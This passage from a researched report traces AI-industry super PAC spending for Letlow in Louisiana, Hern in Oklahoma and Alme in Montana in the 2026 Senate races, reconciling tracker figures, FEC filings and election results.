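On the narrower reading, Summit Ridge is a real vendor if its staff plan the advertising and choose the stations, even if American Mission's allies own it. Its single group of clients and mailbox address would not matter much. If it only forwards money to firms that American Mission has already chosen, it is a conduit, and American Mission should have named those firms. Campaign Legal Center alleges that the companies are conduits, calling them "payment clearinghouses". Its best evidence is the range of services, which a new company with no visible staff would struggle to provide.

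In its complaint, Campaign Legal Center asks for an immediate investigation, civil penalties and an order to stop any violations. Its *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) reports no decision, and there is no known public reply from American Mission or Leading the Future. The lack of a public decision or reply reveals little about the merits, because the law keeps complaints and any formal answers confidential until the FEC closes the case. Summit Ridge was still the only company American Mission named in its reports of June 10 and July 25.

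## Louisiana: Julia Letlow's runoff against John Fleming

American Mission's known spending was higher in Louisiana than in Montana or Oklahoma. The money arrived after Senator Bill Cassidy lost the Republican primary on May 16. Leading the Future announced its pledge within ten days of his defeat, so the pledge could affect only the runoff between Letlow and Fleming and, later, the general election.

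### The new primary and Cassidy's defeat

For most of the past half century, Louisiana put every candidate for Congress on one ballot, open to all voters, and held a runoff if nobody won a majority. In January 2024 Governor Jeff Landry signed a law that brought back separate party primaries. Only Republicans and voters with no party may now vote in the Republican primary. The 2026 contest was the state's first Senate election under party primaries since 2010.

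The change hurt Cassidy. In 2021 he was one of seven Republican senators who voted to convict Trump at his second impeachment trial, and the state party censured him for it. Under the old system he could have sought Democrats' votes, but now he had to win among Republicans and unaffiliated voters, many of whom wanted him out of office.

Landry began recommending Letlow to Trump as a challenger to Cassidy in 2025, according to *U.S. Rep. Julia Letlow, endorsed by Trump, wins the GOP primary* (Beaumont and Brook, 2026). Cassidy spent a year trying to keep Trump from turning on him, but failed. The same month Cassidy lost, Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, Senator John Cornyn of Texas and five Indiana state senators also lost to challengers Trump had endorsed.

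| Candidate | Raised by April 26 ($ million) | Votes on May 16 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia Letlow | 4.4 | 179,903 | 44.8% |
| John Fleming | 11.3 | 113,437 | 28.3% |
| Bill Cassidy | 13.3 | 99,496 | 24.8% |
| Mark Spencer | not listed | 8,338 | 2.1% |

The three main candidates finished in the reverse order of their fundraising. Letlow also raised less for the Senate race than her total suggests, because $2.5 million of it came from her House campaign account, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

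Outside groups made up some of the difference. Three organisations supporting Letlow reported a further $3.8 million for the first quarter, according to the same report. Another super PAC, Save American Freedom, spent more than $520,000 on her in the weeks before the primary. Jaeger reports in *Letlow Super PAC Boosted By Lobbyists & Dark Money* that the super PAC received $470,000 from a nonprofit that Louisiana lobbyists had helped set up a year earlier.

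The technology money that backed Letlow early enough to hurt Cassidy came from the cryptocurrency industry. Follow the Crypto, which tracks that industry's political spending, lists a $350,000 payment by Fellowship PAC for advertising in support of her. The ads first appeared on May 9, a week before the vote.

Direct donations from technology companies and their executives favoured Cassidy, the incumbent, over Letlow. Citation Needed counts $141,000 for Cassidy from people or committees at Palantir, Oracle and Microsoft. Letlow received $34,000 from eight companies or their executives, among them Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are Leading the Future's largest donors.

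### Fleming's case against Letlow

With Cassidy out of the race, Letlow and Fleming argued over who was more loyal to Trump. *Trump-backed Letlow wins Louisiana Senate primary* (Crampton, 2026) called the runoff "a referendum on MAGA credentials". Letlow had Trump's endorsement and promised to work in lockstep with him. Fleming had been Trump's deputy chief of staff and a founder of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of very conservative members of Congress. His advertisements described him as MAGA "long before it was cool".

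Fleming had to explain why Trump had endorsed Letlow instead of him. He told voters that Governor Landry's allies in the White House had kept him from reaching the president, and that when he finally spoke to Trump by telephone, Trump asked why he hadn't called. This account let Fleming criticise the endorsement while blaming Landry rather than Trump. Audacy's *"If you want Cassidy 2.0, vote for Julia Letlow," says John Fleming* reports his claim that Landry had persuaded Trump to back Letlow.

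Fleming's strongest argument against Letlow was her past support for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. She had praised them in 2020 while interviewing to become president of the University of Louisiana at Monroe. Letlow acknowledged this but said she now opposed them. The record was awkward for a candidate running as Trump's choice, since Trump had tried to eliminate such programmes.

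Fleming also campaigned hard against carbon capture, in which companies inject carbon dioxide underground instead of releasing it. He argued that the projects violated landowners' property rights and wasted federal subsidies. The dispute involved large sums of money, and planned pipelines had angered rural communities and divided the state's Republicans.

Fleming made his other accusations in an open letter, *My Appeal to the Voters of Louisiana* (Webster Parish Journal, 2026). He wrote that Letlow had admitted to disclosing 210 stock trades late, and that unnamed parties had referred her campaign to the FEC and the Justice Department. A referral is only a request to investigate, so it proves little by itself.

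*The field is set* (LaRose, 2026) reports that Letlow's side responded by calling her opponents Republicans in name only. The label had worked against Cassidy, but it was hard to apply to Fleming, a founder of the Freedom Caucus.

### The AI video

AI became an issue in the runoff through its use as a campaign tool. In June Fleming reposted a video on X in which an AI-generated Letlow said she had supported DEI because she "didn't know any better". The fake Letlow also said she had hoped to run a university until her husband died and she was "appointed" to replace him in Congress, according to WRNO's *Letlow Criticizes Fleming For Sharing AI Parody Video* (2026).

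The line was cruel and false. Luke Letlow died of complications from COVID-19 after winning a House seat in 2020, and his widow won the seat in a special election, not by appointment.

Letlow called Fleming's sharing of the video "disgraceful and indefensible" and demanded that he take it down. The Center Square's *Fleming in more hot water with state Republicans over latest ad* (2026) reports that two of the state's Republican congressmen, Steve Scalise and Clay Higgins, also criticised him. Fleming answered that he had not made the video, "but it's getting passed around Louisiana for a reason".

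Neither candidate shifted the argument to AI policy, and neither is known to have commented on the AI industry's money. Fleming did complain about "dark money", political spending whose original donors are hidden, but he was accusing Landry. The term doesn't fit Leading the Future well, because its FEC reports list its donors.

### How much American Mission spent

Two trackers give figures for American Mission's support of Letlow, and the figures may overlap. Transformer showed a total of $467,138 on June 19. Citation Needed lists payments of $111,136 on June 18 and $88,913 on June 25. The June 25 payment came after Transformer's total, so it is additional. American Mission spent $556,051 on the runoff if Transformer's total included the June 18 payment, and $667,187 if it did not.

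The larger figure is much more likely, partly because of timing. If the June 18 money paid for advertising that began the same day, American Mission had until just before midnight on June 19 to report it under the 24-hour rule. Its June 10 filing reached the FEC only about four hours before its deadline. A total that Transformer displayed on June 19 would probably not have included the new payment.

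A later total also fits the larger figure of $667,187. In July, Citation Needed put the spending it tracked in Louisiana's Senate race at "$1 million", including $350,000 from Fellowship PAC. Together, those two amounts come to $1,017,187, which rounds to $1 million. Using $556,051 instead gives $906,051, which is too far from $1 million for the site's usual rounding, since the same page shortens $79,100 to $79,000. This assumes that no other tracked committee had spent money in the race by then, and the site's later account lists none.

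American Mission's first payment is harder to date. Citation Needed's list goes back to June 12 and contains no other entries for Letlow, so the committee must have paid the $467,138, possibly in several payments, by that day. None of it appears in American Mission's June 10 filing, which covers only Oklahoma and Alabama. The first payment probably came after the pledge in late May.

American Mission kept spending after Letlow won the nomination. By November, it and Fellowship PAC had together spent $1,523,384 on her, according to Citation Needed. Subtracting Fellowship's $350,000 leaves $1,173,384 for American Mission, about $506,000 more than it had spent by the runoff.

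| When American Mission paid | Contest | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| By June 12 | Runoff | $467,138 |
| June 18 | Runoff | $111,136 |
| June 25 | Runoff | $88,913 |
| | **Runoff total** | **$667,187** |
| After the runoff | General election | about $506,000 |
| | **Total for Letlow** | **about $1,173,000** |

Citation Needed says that the two committees supported Letlow in the primary, the runoff and the general election. Fellowship's advertising on May 9 is enough to explain the mention of the primary, and no dated payment shows that American Mission was also helping her against Cassidy that early.

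The runoff total is also within about $500 of one third of $2 million. Leading the Future may have planned to divide its pledge equally among the three candidates. But it never said so, and its reported spending for Hern does not match an equal share, so the closeness of the Louisiana figure could easily be a coincidence.

### What the advertisements were

American Mission described both of its late June payments only as "media placement", without naming the medium. Unlike its reports for Hern, these entries do not mention text messages. Both trackers class all the money as support for Letlow rather than opposition to Fleming, but an advertisement reported as supporting one candidate can consist mostly of attacks on the other.

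No script or recording of the Letlow advertisements has been found, so whether they mentioned AI is unknown. The committee's work elsewhere suggests that they did not. Before the Texas primary in March, American Mission ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for the House, that called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the advertisement never explicitly mentioned AI and came closest with a line about investing in technology to "defeat China".

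A similar message would have suited Louisiana. Letlow's main advantage was Trump's endorsement, which was enough for some voters. "I always vote whatever Trump wants," Barbara Dufrene told the Associated Press. An advertisement about a national AI framework would have been poorly suited to reaching her. If American Mission did copy its Texas approach, the message itself would not have shown voters that the AI industry had paid for it.

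### Other money in the runoff

American Mission was a minor participant in the runoff. Beaumont and Brook, using figures from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact, reported that the two campaigns each spent roughly $1 million on advertising between May 16 and the runoff. One super PAC supporting Letlow spent $4.1 million in the same six weeks, about six times as much as American Mission.

These sums total about $6.8 million. American Mission supplied about 10% of that total and about 12% of the money on Letlow's side. Both percentages are probably a little high, because they leave out smaller groups and American Mission's total may include costs that AdImpact doesn't count.

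American Mission spent almost as much on the runoff as Letlow's campaign raised from donors over roughly the same period. Her campaign committee, Julia Letlow for Louisiana (2026), reported $675,238 in contributions from June 8 to June 30. Spending on that scale is noticeable help to a candidate, even if most viewers saw far more advertisements from others.

That somebody was probably the Accountability Project, a super PAC that ran a website and advertisements attacking Fleming. Koenig reports in *Jeff Landry's Allies and the Dark Money Battle Over Louisiana's Senate Runoff* that it paid People Who Think more than $8 million between March and June. The firm belongs to Jay Connaughton, a political consultant to Landry. The $8 million also covers polling, production and the weeks before the first round, which would explain why it far exceeds AdImpact's figure of $4.1 million.

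Koenig's article is an opinion piece by a critic of these groups, and its donation figures appear inconsistent. Koenig first writes that Hope in Action, the Accountability Project's largest donor, gave more than $3 million between April and June, but later gives the figure for 2026 as more than $2 million. Koenig connects Hope in Action to Letlow's joint fundraising committee and concedes that the arrangements are legal.

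The article also quotes a *Times-Picayune* report that Landry met about 15 carbon capture executives at the Governor's Mansion on April 20. According to an unnamed attendee, he warned them that a Fleming victory would hurt their business. The executives then heard a pitch to raise $1.5 million to defeat Fleming. Landry confirmed the meeting but would not discuss it.

If the account is right, the carbon capture industry had a much clearer motive than the AI industry did. Fleming was campaigning against carbon capture companies' projects by name, and the sum their executives heard about was more than twice what American Mission spent on the runoff. Fleming is not known to have threatened AI companies.

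A donation to a super PAC supporting Letlow led to a legal complaint. In August, Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Federal Contractor Illegally Contributed $100,000 to Letlow-Supporting Super PAC* (2026) accused MMR Constructors, a Baton Rouge company, of breaking the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. The complaint does not involve American Mission, though Campaign Legal Center had complained about American Mission's vendor in May.

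Spending was even higher in the first round. By March 30, a single super PAC, Louisiana Freedom Fund (2026), had reported $7.4 million in independent expenditures on the Senate primary, including $505,468 for one purchase of ads about Letlow. Louisiana Republicans had seen months of expensive political advertising before American Mission bought any for the runoff.

### The results

The published polls suggested Fleming was catching up. Two surveys in the second half of May had Letlow ahead by 15 points or more, although a third had her up by one. A poll on June 15 and 16 gave her 40% to Fleming's 38%, with 22% undecided. JMC Analytics, a Republican firm, then put Fleming five points ahead on June 21 and 22. The last poll, which Quantus Insights finished three days before the vote, had Letlow leading by three. American Mission made its June 18 and June 25 payments when Letlow's victory looked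 least certain.

Letlow won the June 27 runoff with 180,002 votes (56.9%) to Fleming's 136,591 (43.1%). News From The States reported that the Associated Press called the race 45 minutes after the polls closed.

Turnout fell by about a fifth, from 401,174 votes in May to 316,593. Letlow received only 99 more votes than in the first round, while Fleming gained 23,154, roughly a third of the 66,600 or so he needed to match her. Some voters must have switched or stayed home, so the candidates' supporters were not exactly the same people in both rounds, but Letlow did not need to win over many of Cassidy's supporters.

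In November Letlow won the seat by 746,466 votes to 720,516, a margin of less than two percentage points, in a state Trump had carried by 22. Her Democratic opponent was Jamie Davis, a farmer who wanted a moratorium on AI data centers. His name appears as "Jamie Duncan" in a photo caption in LaRose's newsletter, but it is correct in the headline below the caption, in Hawkins (2026), *Julia Letlow narrowly wins Louisiana U.S. Senate seat*, and in Gallinaro (2026), *Closer than you think*.

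## Oklahoma: Kevin Hern, backed by rival AI super PACs

Kevin Hern had a much easier race than Letlow. By the time Leading the Future announced its pledge, he had held Trump's endorsement for more than two months, no well-known Republican was running against him, and his campaign had raised more than $8 million. American Mission still paid for advertising on his behalf, and Defending Our Values, from the rival network, spent more on advertising for him.

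### How the seat opened

On March 5, 2026, Trump announced that Senator Markwayne Mullin would replace Kristi Noem as secretary of homeland security. Hern, a Tulsa congressman who once owned a string of McDonald's restaurants, entered the race for Mullin's seat the following week. Trump endorsed him on March 13. The other Republicans thought to be considering the race then said they would not run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hern Sees Himself Replacing Mullin as House-Senate Go-Between* (2026).

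Hern says in Fox News' *Trump-backed Hern details the one thing his voters really want* that Trump endorsed him "in the first 48 hours" because of his work in Congress. He must have been counting from the launch of his campaign, because Trump endorsed him eight days after choosing Mullin.

Hern was already ahead when Trump backed him. Pulse Decision Science, a Republican polling firm, polled him against two possible opponents between March 7 and 9. He led Governor Kevin Stitt by 52% to 40% and Representative Stephanie Bice by 49% to 37%. Those results may have discouraged both of them, but a 12-point gap can be closed in the three months before a primary. Trump's support made that much harder in a state where he had won all 77 counties three times, as Fox News noted.

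State law also kept the temporary senator out of the race. The governor may fill a vacancy until voters elect a replacement, but the appointee must have belonged to the departing senator's party for the previous five years. The appointee must also swear not to run for the seat when it is next on the ballot (Oklahoma House of Representatives, 2026). On March 24, the day after the Senate confirmed Mullin, Stitt appointed Alan Armstrong, a former chief executive of the pipeline company Williams. Armstrong signed the oath that day, so Hern did not have to face an incumbent.

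### The length of the term

Mullin's term ends on January 3, 2027, only two months after the November election, so Fox News was wrong that the winner would serve the last two years of it. Oklahomans elected James Inhofe to the seat in 2020 for six years. Inhofe resigned early, and Mullin won a special election in 2022 to serve the remaining four years.

Mullin would have been up for re-election in November 2026 anyway, according to AP's *Oklahoma’s governor picks energy executive Alan Armstrong to fill US Senate seat*. Ellis Insight (2026), an election newsletter, wrote in March that the winner of the regular election would get a full six-year term. Fox may have confused Oklahoma with Florida or Ohio, which both held Senate elections in 2026 for the last two years of a term.

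In March, News From The States expected Armstrong to stay until January, while Ellis Insight expected him to leave soon after the November election. Armstrong left early, and Hern, who won the election, filled the final weeks of the old term. Hubbard reports in *Kevin Hern sworn in early as Oklahoma's newest senator* (2026) that Hern took the oath on November 30, about five weeks before his own term began, which gave him seniority over the other new senators.

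### What American Mission spent

American Mission reported $220,616.55 for Hern on June 10, and Citation Needed lists another $252,901 from the committee on July 2, assigned to the general election.

Transformer has published two different totals for American Mission's spending. On July 27 it showed $473,518 and linked to two FEC filings. On August 28 its page for the Republican primary showed only $252,902 and one filing. American Mission almost certainly spent more than that on the primary. The August page could give the impression that the July filing replaced the June one, but it almost certainly did not.

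The June and July figures add up to the total that Transformer showed in July, which is consistent with two separate amounts. If the July filing had been a correction, Transformer's software should have dropped the June money by July 27.

The dates also make it less likely that the later entry corrects the June 10 filing. A correction would still describe advertising that appeared on June 9 for the primary, but the later entry is dated 16 days after the primary and lists a different election.

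The August page probably contains a sorting error. By then Transformer had marked the primary as concluded and was listing it separately, and its software may have put the July payment on the wrong page and dropped the June one. American Mission could have withdrawn its June filing during August, but no withdrawal has turned up, and the committee would have had little reason to withdraw a filing for advertising that had run two months earlier. The figures $252,901 and $252,902 differ only because the two sites handle cents differently.

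American Mission therefore spent $220,616.55 on Hern before the vote and about $473,500 in all. The first figure is unlikely to omit a late payment, because the monthly report due on July 20 had to include any last-minute advertising, and a week after that date Transformer's total still included only the June and July amounts.

American Mission's July payment made little sense as election strategy. The vote was four months away, and the Democrats would not choose their nominee until a runoff on August 25. The Cook Political Report, a forecaster, rated the seat solidly Republican, according to CAWP (2026), a research centre on women in politics at Rutgers University. The payment was more than twice the $115,954 that the eventual Democratic nominee, N'Kiyla Jasmine Thomas, had raised by mid-October. Leading the Future has not explained the payment. It may have been keeping a promise or seeking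 goodwill from a man who was almost certain to become a senator.

### The larger backer

Defending Our Values reported spending $808,341 on Hern, about $800,000 of it on television time and the rest on production. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* dates the filings to May 11 and 12. Given the 48-hour reporting rule, the advertising probably began between May 9 and 12. It could have run for about five weeks before the primary, compared with one week for American Mission's.

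| Date | Super PAC | Election | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 11–12 (filed) | Defending Our Values | Primary | $808,341 |
| June 9 (first appeared) | American Mission | Primary | $220,617 |
| July 2 (listed) | American Mission | General | $252,901 |
| | | **Total** | **$1,281,859** |

Before the primary, Defending Our Values supplied 79% of the two groups' money for Hern. Its total for him was still $808,341 on December 1, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), so it added nothing for the general election. The committee spent about three times as much on Hern as on Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska ($262,625), the other Senate candidate it backed that spring.

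Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, runs Defending Our Values. He founded Public First, the organisation behind the network, with Brad Carson, a Democrat who once represented part of Oklahoma in the House. Deseret News (2026) reports that they created it to support candidates who would pursue legislative safeguards for new AI models. A sister committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC, supports Democrats.

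Almost all of the committee's money comes from within the network. Transformer found that it had raised $8.41 million by September 30, including about $7.9 million from the nonprofit Public First Action and $300,000 from Public First. Five individuals gave a total of $161,000, including $100,000 from Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic, and $50,000 from Todor Markov, whose listed employer is Meta.

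Anthropic is the nonprofit's best-known donor. When it announced its $20 million contribution to Public First Action in February, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy, according to WYSU (2026). The company also pointed to the "vast resources" going to political groups that oppose more regulation.

*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* counts $50 million in donations to Public First Action. Anthropic gave about two fifths of that, and the other $30 million came from donors the group has not named. Some of Anthropic's money may well have gone towards the Oklahoma advertising, but no public record connects a particular donor's money to a particular candidate, so this evidence does not show that Anthropic paid for Hern's advertisements.

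The two networks withhold different information. Leading the Future names its donors, but American Mission names only one vendor. In its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for May 28 to June 3, Defending Our Values named four firms, based in Pennsylvania, North Carolina, Kentucky and Virginia, that produced advertising or mail for House candidates in Georgia and Utah. But most of its income came from a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Although Defending Our Values favours transparency in AI, it disclosed less than Leading the Future about who was paying for Hern's television advertising.

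### Why both groups chose him

Neither network has given a reason specific to Hern. Moffatt's comments about "pro-innovation leaders" and a national framework applied to all three Senate candidates. Stewart gave his fullest explanation to Deseret News while discussing a House race in Utah: "We think that there should be reasonable guidelines for AI development."

Hern had a thin record on AI. He had praised its effect on productivity and acknowledged worries about privacy, which makes him a possible ally for either network but not an obvious champion for one of them.

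The safety network wasn't responding to Leading the Future's pledge when it backed Hern, because it acted first. Defending Our Values had reported its spending by May 12, and Transformer reported on May 16 that Public First would spend $800,000 on Hern. Leading the Future endorsed him on May 22 and announced its pledge by May 26. The safety network might still have expected its rival to back the frontrunner.

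Trump's endorsement, which Hern, Letlow and Alme all had, is a simpler explanation for Leading the Future's choices than a response to Public First. The group could have backed Hern so that a likely senator would not feel grateful only to the other side, but that would not explain why it also chose Letlow and Alme, who are not on Defending Our Values' list of candidates.

Hern is the only candidate listed as supported by both networks in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, whose log runs to June 22. In New York, the two networks were spending millions of dollars against each other over Alex Bores.

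Hern could satisfy both networks by supporting a national framework with strict safety rules, if the industry accepted them. Otherwise, at least one network will probably be disappointed. A group can accept that risk if it is spending mainly to gain access, and Hern's strong position suggests that both cared more about access than about rescuing his campaign.

No script or recording of either group's ads for Hern has come to light, so it is unknown whether voters heard anything about AI. Hern was campaigning on other issues. In an interview Fox News published after the primary, he said the subject voters constantly raised was the SAVE America Act, a bill on voter identification and proof of citizenship. Fox's account also quotes him saying that Oklahomans "love the fact that I support the president", and does not mention AI.

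### The results

Hern won the June 16 primary with more than five times as many votes as his nearest opponent. Since he had a majority, he avoided a runoff in August.

| Candidate | Background | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Hern | Congressman | 267,222 | 69.8% |
| Ty England | Country singer | 51,875 | 13.5% |
| William Sean Buckner | Air Force veteran, former estate agent | 26,444 | 6.9% |
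| Brian Ragain | Nurse, retired firefighter | 22,478 | 5.9% |
| Nick Hankins | Business intelligence developer | 15,066 | 3.9% |

A runoff had looked like the only real danger to Hern. A JMC Analytics poll on June 2 and 3 put him at 41% and England at 8%, with 44% undecided. Among decided voters, Hern had about 73%, slightly more than he went on to win. The poll was taken before American Mission began advertising but about three weeks after Defending Our Values did, so it cannot show where Hern would have stood without outside help. His campaign could reach voters without that help, since it had $8.2 million in cash at the end of March. American Mission spent less than 3% of that amount before the primary.

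In November Hern beat Thomas, a nurse, by 639,860 votes to 439,522, or 57.2% to 39.3%. Three minor candidates shared the rest. Hern's 18-point margin was about half of Trump's 34-point margin in 2024, even though Hern had raised more than 90 times as much money as Thomas by mid-October.

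## Montana: Kurt Alme and the spending that does not appear in the filings

Kurt Alme's primary was even safer than Hern's. When Leading the Future announced its pledge, he faced two Republicans with no reported money, and election officials had already mailed absentee ballots. No known filing shows American Mission spending anything to help him win the nomination. An anonymous tracker lists one $286,000 payment in an entry dated after the primary, but no other source confirms it.

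### How Alme became the favourite

Senator Steve Daines was seeking a third term until minutes before candidate filing closed at 5 p.m. on March 4, 2026. The secretary of state's office received Alme's paperwork at 4:52 p.m., KPAX (2026) reported. Daines then withdrew, and both he and Trump endorsed Alme.

Alme was Montana's US attorney, the state's chief federal prosecutor, during both of Trump's terms. He had also been budget director and revenue director under two Republican governors.

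Trump openly acknowledged the arrangement, writing that Daines had decided to "pass the torch" and that he was endorsing Alme "based on Steve's strongest recommendation", according to Bloomberg Government's *When Lawmakers Don’t Want Their Replacements Left Up to Chance* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) also quotes him as saying that Daines would have stayed if Alme had been less talented.

It was the second such handover in Montana that week. Two days earlier, Representative Ryan Zinke had announced his retirement, citing his health, and quickly endorsed Aaron Flint, a radio host who had once worked for him. Trump backed Flint too. Al Olszewski, a former state senator running for Zinke's seat, accused Daines and Zinke of betraying Montanans and urged voters to reject their chosen successors (Brown, 2026, *Montana Republican U.S. Sen. Steve Daines drops reelection bid*).

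Seth Bodnar, a former president of the University of Montana, launched his independent Senate campaign on the day Daines withdrew. He said Daines had acted "to coronate his handpicked successor" instead of giving Republicans a say. The Democratic super PAC American Bridge 21st Century made the same complaint in April. Its *Kurt Alme’s Installed Candidacy Undermines the Voices of Montana Voters* (2026) argued that the timing "effectively guaranteed" Alme the nomination by leaving possible challengers no time to enter.

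All these critics wanted Alme or Flint to lose, but Trump's own account supports their main point. A Republican who would have run for an open seat, but not against Daines, had no chance to enter the race.

Daines told Semafor that he timed his exit to avoid an expensive fight, according to Particle.news' *Daines Exits at Deadline, Clearing Path for Trump-Endorsed Kurt Alme*, after CNN had reported that the move would also keep leading Democrats out of the race. His concern about cost was reasonable, since his 2020 contest with Governor Steve Bullock was then the most expensive campaign in Montana's history. No well-known Democrat filed by the deadline. But the benefit to the party doesn't answer the complaint that Republican voters lost a real choice.

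### The June 2 primary

Alme's opponents were Lee Calhoun and Charles A. Walking Child. Citation Needed shows no money raised by either man and no outside spending for or against them. Alme had raised $1.18 million, and outside groups had spent another $850,000 to support him. He won the nomination on June 2.

Leading the Future had little time to affect that result. It announced the pledge between 7 and 16 days before the primary, and its previous pledge in Montana had taken 16 days to produce any reported spending. On April 7 it promised $1.5 million for Flint and two other House candidates. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists American Mission's first filing for Flint on April 23.

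Alme had more use for the money after the primary. Everett (2026) wrote in *Why groups are spending big in Montana's Democratic Senate primary* that both parties saw the general election as a contest between Alme, the favourite, and Bodnar. According to Miller, the last reports before the primary showed that Bodnar had raised more than $754,000 since March, compared with $259,000 for Alme. If Leading the Future had divided its pledge equally, Alme's third would have been more than half of everything he had raised.

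The technology industry had given Alme little directly. Citation Needed counts $7,000 from AI and cryptocurrency companies and people associated with them, compared with $17,500 for Bodnar and $58,300 for Daines.

### What the trackers show

On June 8, six days after the primary, Citation Needed's page for the race listed no spending by AI committees in either the primary or the general election. It also listed no advertisements from them, although the site collects those mostly by hand and warns that it may miss some.

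For the primary, this is fairly good evidence, because under the 24-hour rule only very small purchases, and advertising that started on June 1 or 2, could have waited for the monthly report.

In the conflicting entry, dated June 19, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* records $286,000 for Alme from American Mission, describes him as a new candidate for the committee and notes that his race is separate from Flint's. Citation Needed's June 8 page predates that entry by 11 days, so it cannot refute it.

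The anonymous tracker has a good record on amounts. Its figures for Hern and Barry Moore match American Mission's June 10 filing, and the $467,000 it recorded for Letlow on June 17 matches Transformer's total. It is less reliable on election dates. It misdated Alabama's runoff and put Jay Obernolte's California primary in March, though it correctly gave June 2 for another Californian, Jimmy Panetta. These errors are a reason to check the Alme entry but not to dismiss it.

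Citation Needed's list of payments from June 12 to July 2 includes none for Alme. The site sorts payments by expenditure date, so the list would omit any earlier payment, as it omits the first $467,138 for Letlow.

A copy of Citation Needed's Montana page from late October shows American Mission's support for Flint and nothing for Alme. The text had not changed since June, so the site may have stopped updating the page, which weakens this evidence. Alme does not appear in American Mission's reports of June 10, July 25 and July 26 either, but this is not surprising because each report covers new spending in other states.

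American Mission's monthly report for June should settle the question, since it must include any payment for Alme that month. Without a matching filing, the $286,000 is a tracker's unconfirmed figure.

### American Mission's money for Aaron Flint

American Mission spent heavily in Montana, but on Flint's campaign for the state's first House district. Readers could easily credit that money to Alme because both men were Republicans with Trump's endorsement, both were the chosen successors of retiring incumbents, and both won primaries on June 2. Transformer's Montana page, as of May 25, also listed $428,924 in AI-linked spending statewide. All of it was for Flint, but a reader who had just heard about the Senate pledge could have assumed it was for Alme.

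The trackers disagree about how much Flint received.

| Tracker | American Mission's support for Flint | What the figure appears to include |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | $428,924 | The first filing, in April |
| Citation Needed | $590,428 | The April filing and smaller payments in May, mostly for mail |
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | about $877,000 | The same payments and about $287,000 more, logged on May 25 |

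Transformer's figure for the House race is too low. Its page still showed $428,924 after Flint had won, although American Mission had sent several rounds of mail for him in May. The site also lists no payment for Alme, but given that gap, this is weak evidence that none was made.

Citation Needed also reports that Guardrails Alliance, another group it classes as an AI committee, spent $412,500 against Flint. Guardrails Alliance also paid for advertising supporting Alex Bores in New York. The total at the top of Citation Needed's entry, about $1 million for the House race, includes both figures, but two fifths of it was meant to defeat Flint.

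The other two trackers agree until late May. The anonymous tracker listed $590,000 for Flint before its May 25 entry raised the total to $877,000. The $287,000 increase is almost exactly the sum it later listed for Alme, and the difference could be due to rounding. American Mission's other payments for Flint that month were also much smaller, roughly $36,000 to $54,000 each.

American Mission may have bought advertising for Alme in late May, with the committee or the tracker first assigning the cost to Flint. The June 19 entry would then be a correction, and the advertising would have run before the primary. The timing fits this explanation, because the same May 25 entry records the committee's first money for Obernolte, whom Leading the Future was also backing that month.

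Citation Needed's figures make this less likely, because its pages should have shown the $287,000 under either man after the primary, but they show it under neither. The similarity may also be a coincidence, since American Mission often spent about that much at once. It reported $262,000 for Houston Gaines in Georgia, $260,000 for Obernolte and, in a single purchase, $278,000 for Tom Sell in Texas. Only the original filings can show whether the two entries describe one payment.

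### Where the money for Alme may have gone

Leading the Future is not known to have said anything more about Alme after Fox News reported the pledge, either to confirm that it had spent the money or to announce a change of plan.

It may have saved the money for the general election, as American Mission did with part of its support for Letlow and Hern. If the June 19 entry records new advertising, that part came to at least $286,000. The committee spent more on Hern after his primary than before it, even though he was safer than Alme. It could have afforded to do the same in Montana with the $10 million that Axios reported it received in the spring.

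The group may have spent the money elsewhere. American Mission supported several Senate candidates who were not part of the pledge, including Moore in Alabama ($330,084, according to Citation Needed) and Harriet Hageman in Wyoming. American Mission's July 26 report lists a single payment of $276,802.78 for media placement for Hageman, which brought her total to $333,254.41. Citation Needed also lists $374,286 for Lindsey Graham and $1,194,965 for Darline Graham in South Carolina.

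Those four candidates received about $2.2 million, more than Leading the Future had pledged to Letlow, Alme and Hern together. But American Mission had enough money to support Alme too, so its spending in other states does not show that it diverted money from him. Wyoming's August primary and South Carolina's runoff may have given it other reasons to spend there.

Alternatively, the network may have paid for something it did not have to report as an independent expenditure, such as an issue advertisement from its nonprofit, Build American AI. There is no positive evidence for this in Montana. The nonprofit planned campaigns for state legislators in eight states, but Montana was not one of them.

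Alternatively, the group may never have spent the money. By late May Alme hardly needed help to win the nomination, and an announcement alone was enough to show him and Trump that the group supported them. This explanation fits the trackers if the June 19 entry is wrong. If the entry is right, the explanation can apply only to whatever the group intended to spend beyond $286,000.

### Who paid for the other advertising

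Most of the known outside money came from groups with no link to the AI industry, and most of it was spent in the Democratic primary. Lutey's *Mystery PAC that boosted Bankhead exits Senate race, leaving a financial void* reports that Progressive Vet PAC spent more than $3.3 million promoting Alani Bankhead and opposing her rival Reilly Neill. More Jobs, Less Government, a super PAC aligned with Daines, spent $1.76 million calling Neill too liberal and claiming that Bankhead would work with Trump. Everett explains that Republicans suspected Bankhead would leave the race to Bodnar, while Democrats thought Neill was more likely to split the vote against Alme. On the Republican side, Public Domain's *Super PAC With Ties To Anti-Federal Land Movement* reports that the American Leadership Fund, also tied to Daines, ran television and radio advertisements presenting Alme as a defender of public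 lands and Trump's agenda. After the primary, AFP Action (2026), a conservative group, included Alme in a $6.3 million advertising campaign across several states. Lutey counted $869,000 in PAC advertising for Alme or Bodnar between the primary and early July. That total could include $286,000 from American Mission, but Lutey does not name the PACs.

### The general election

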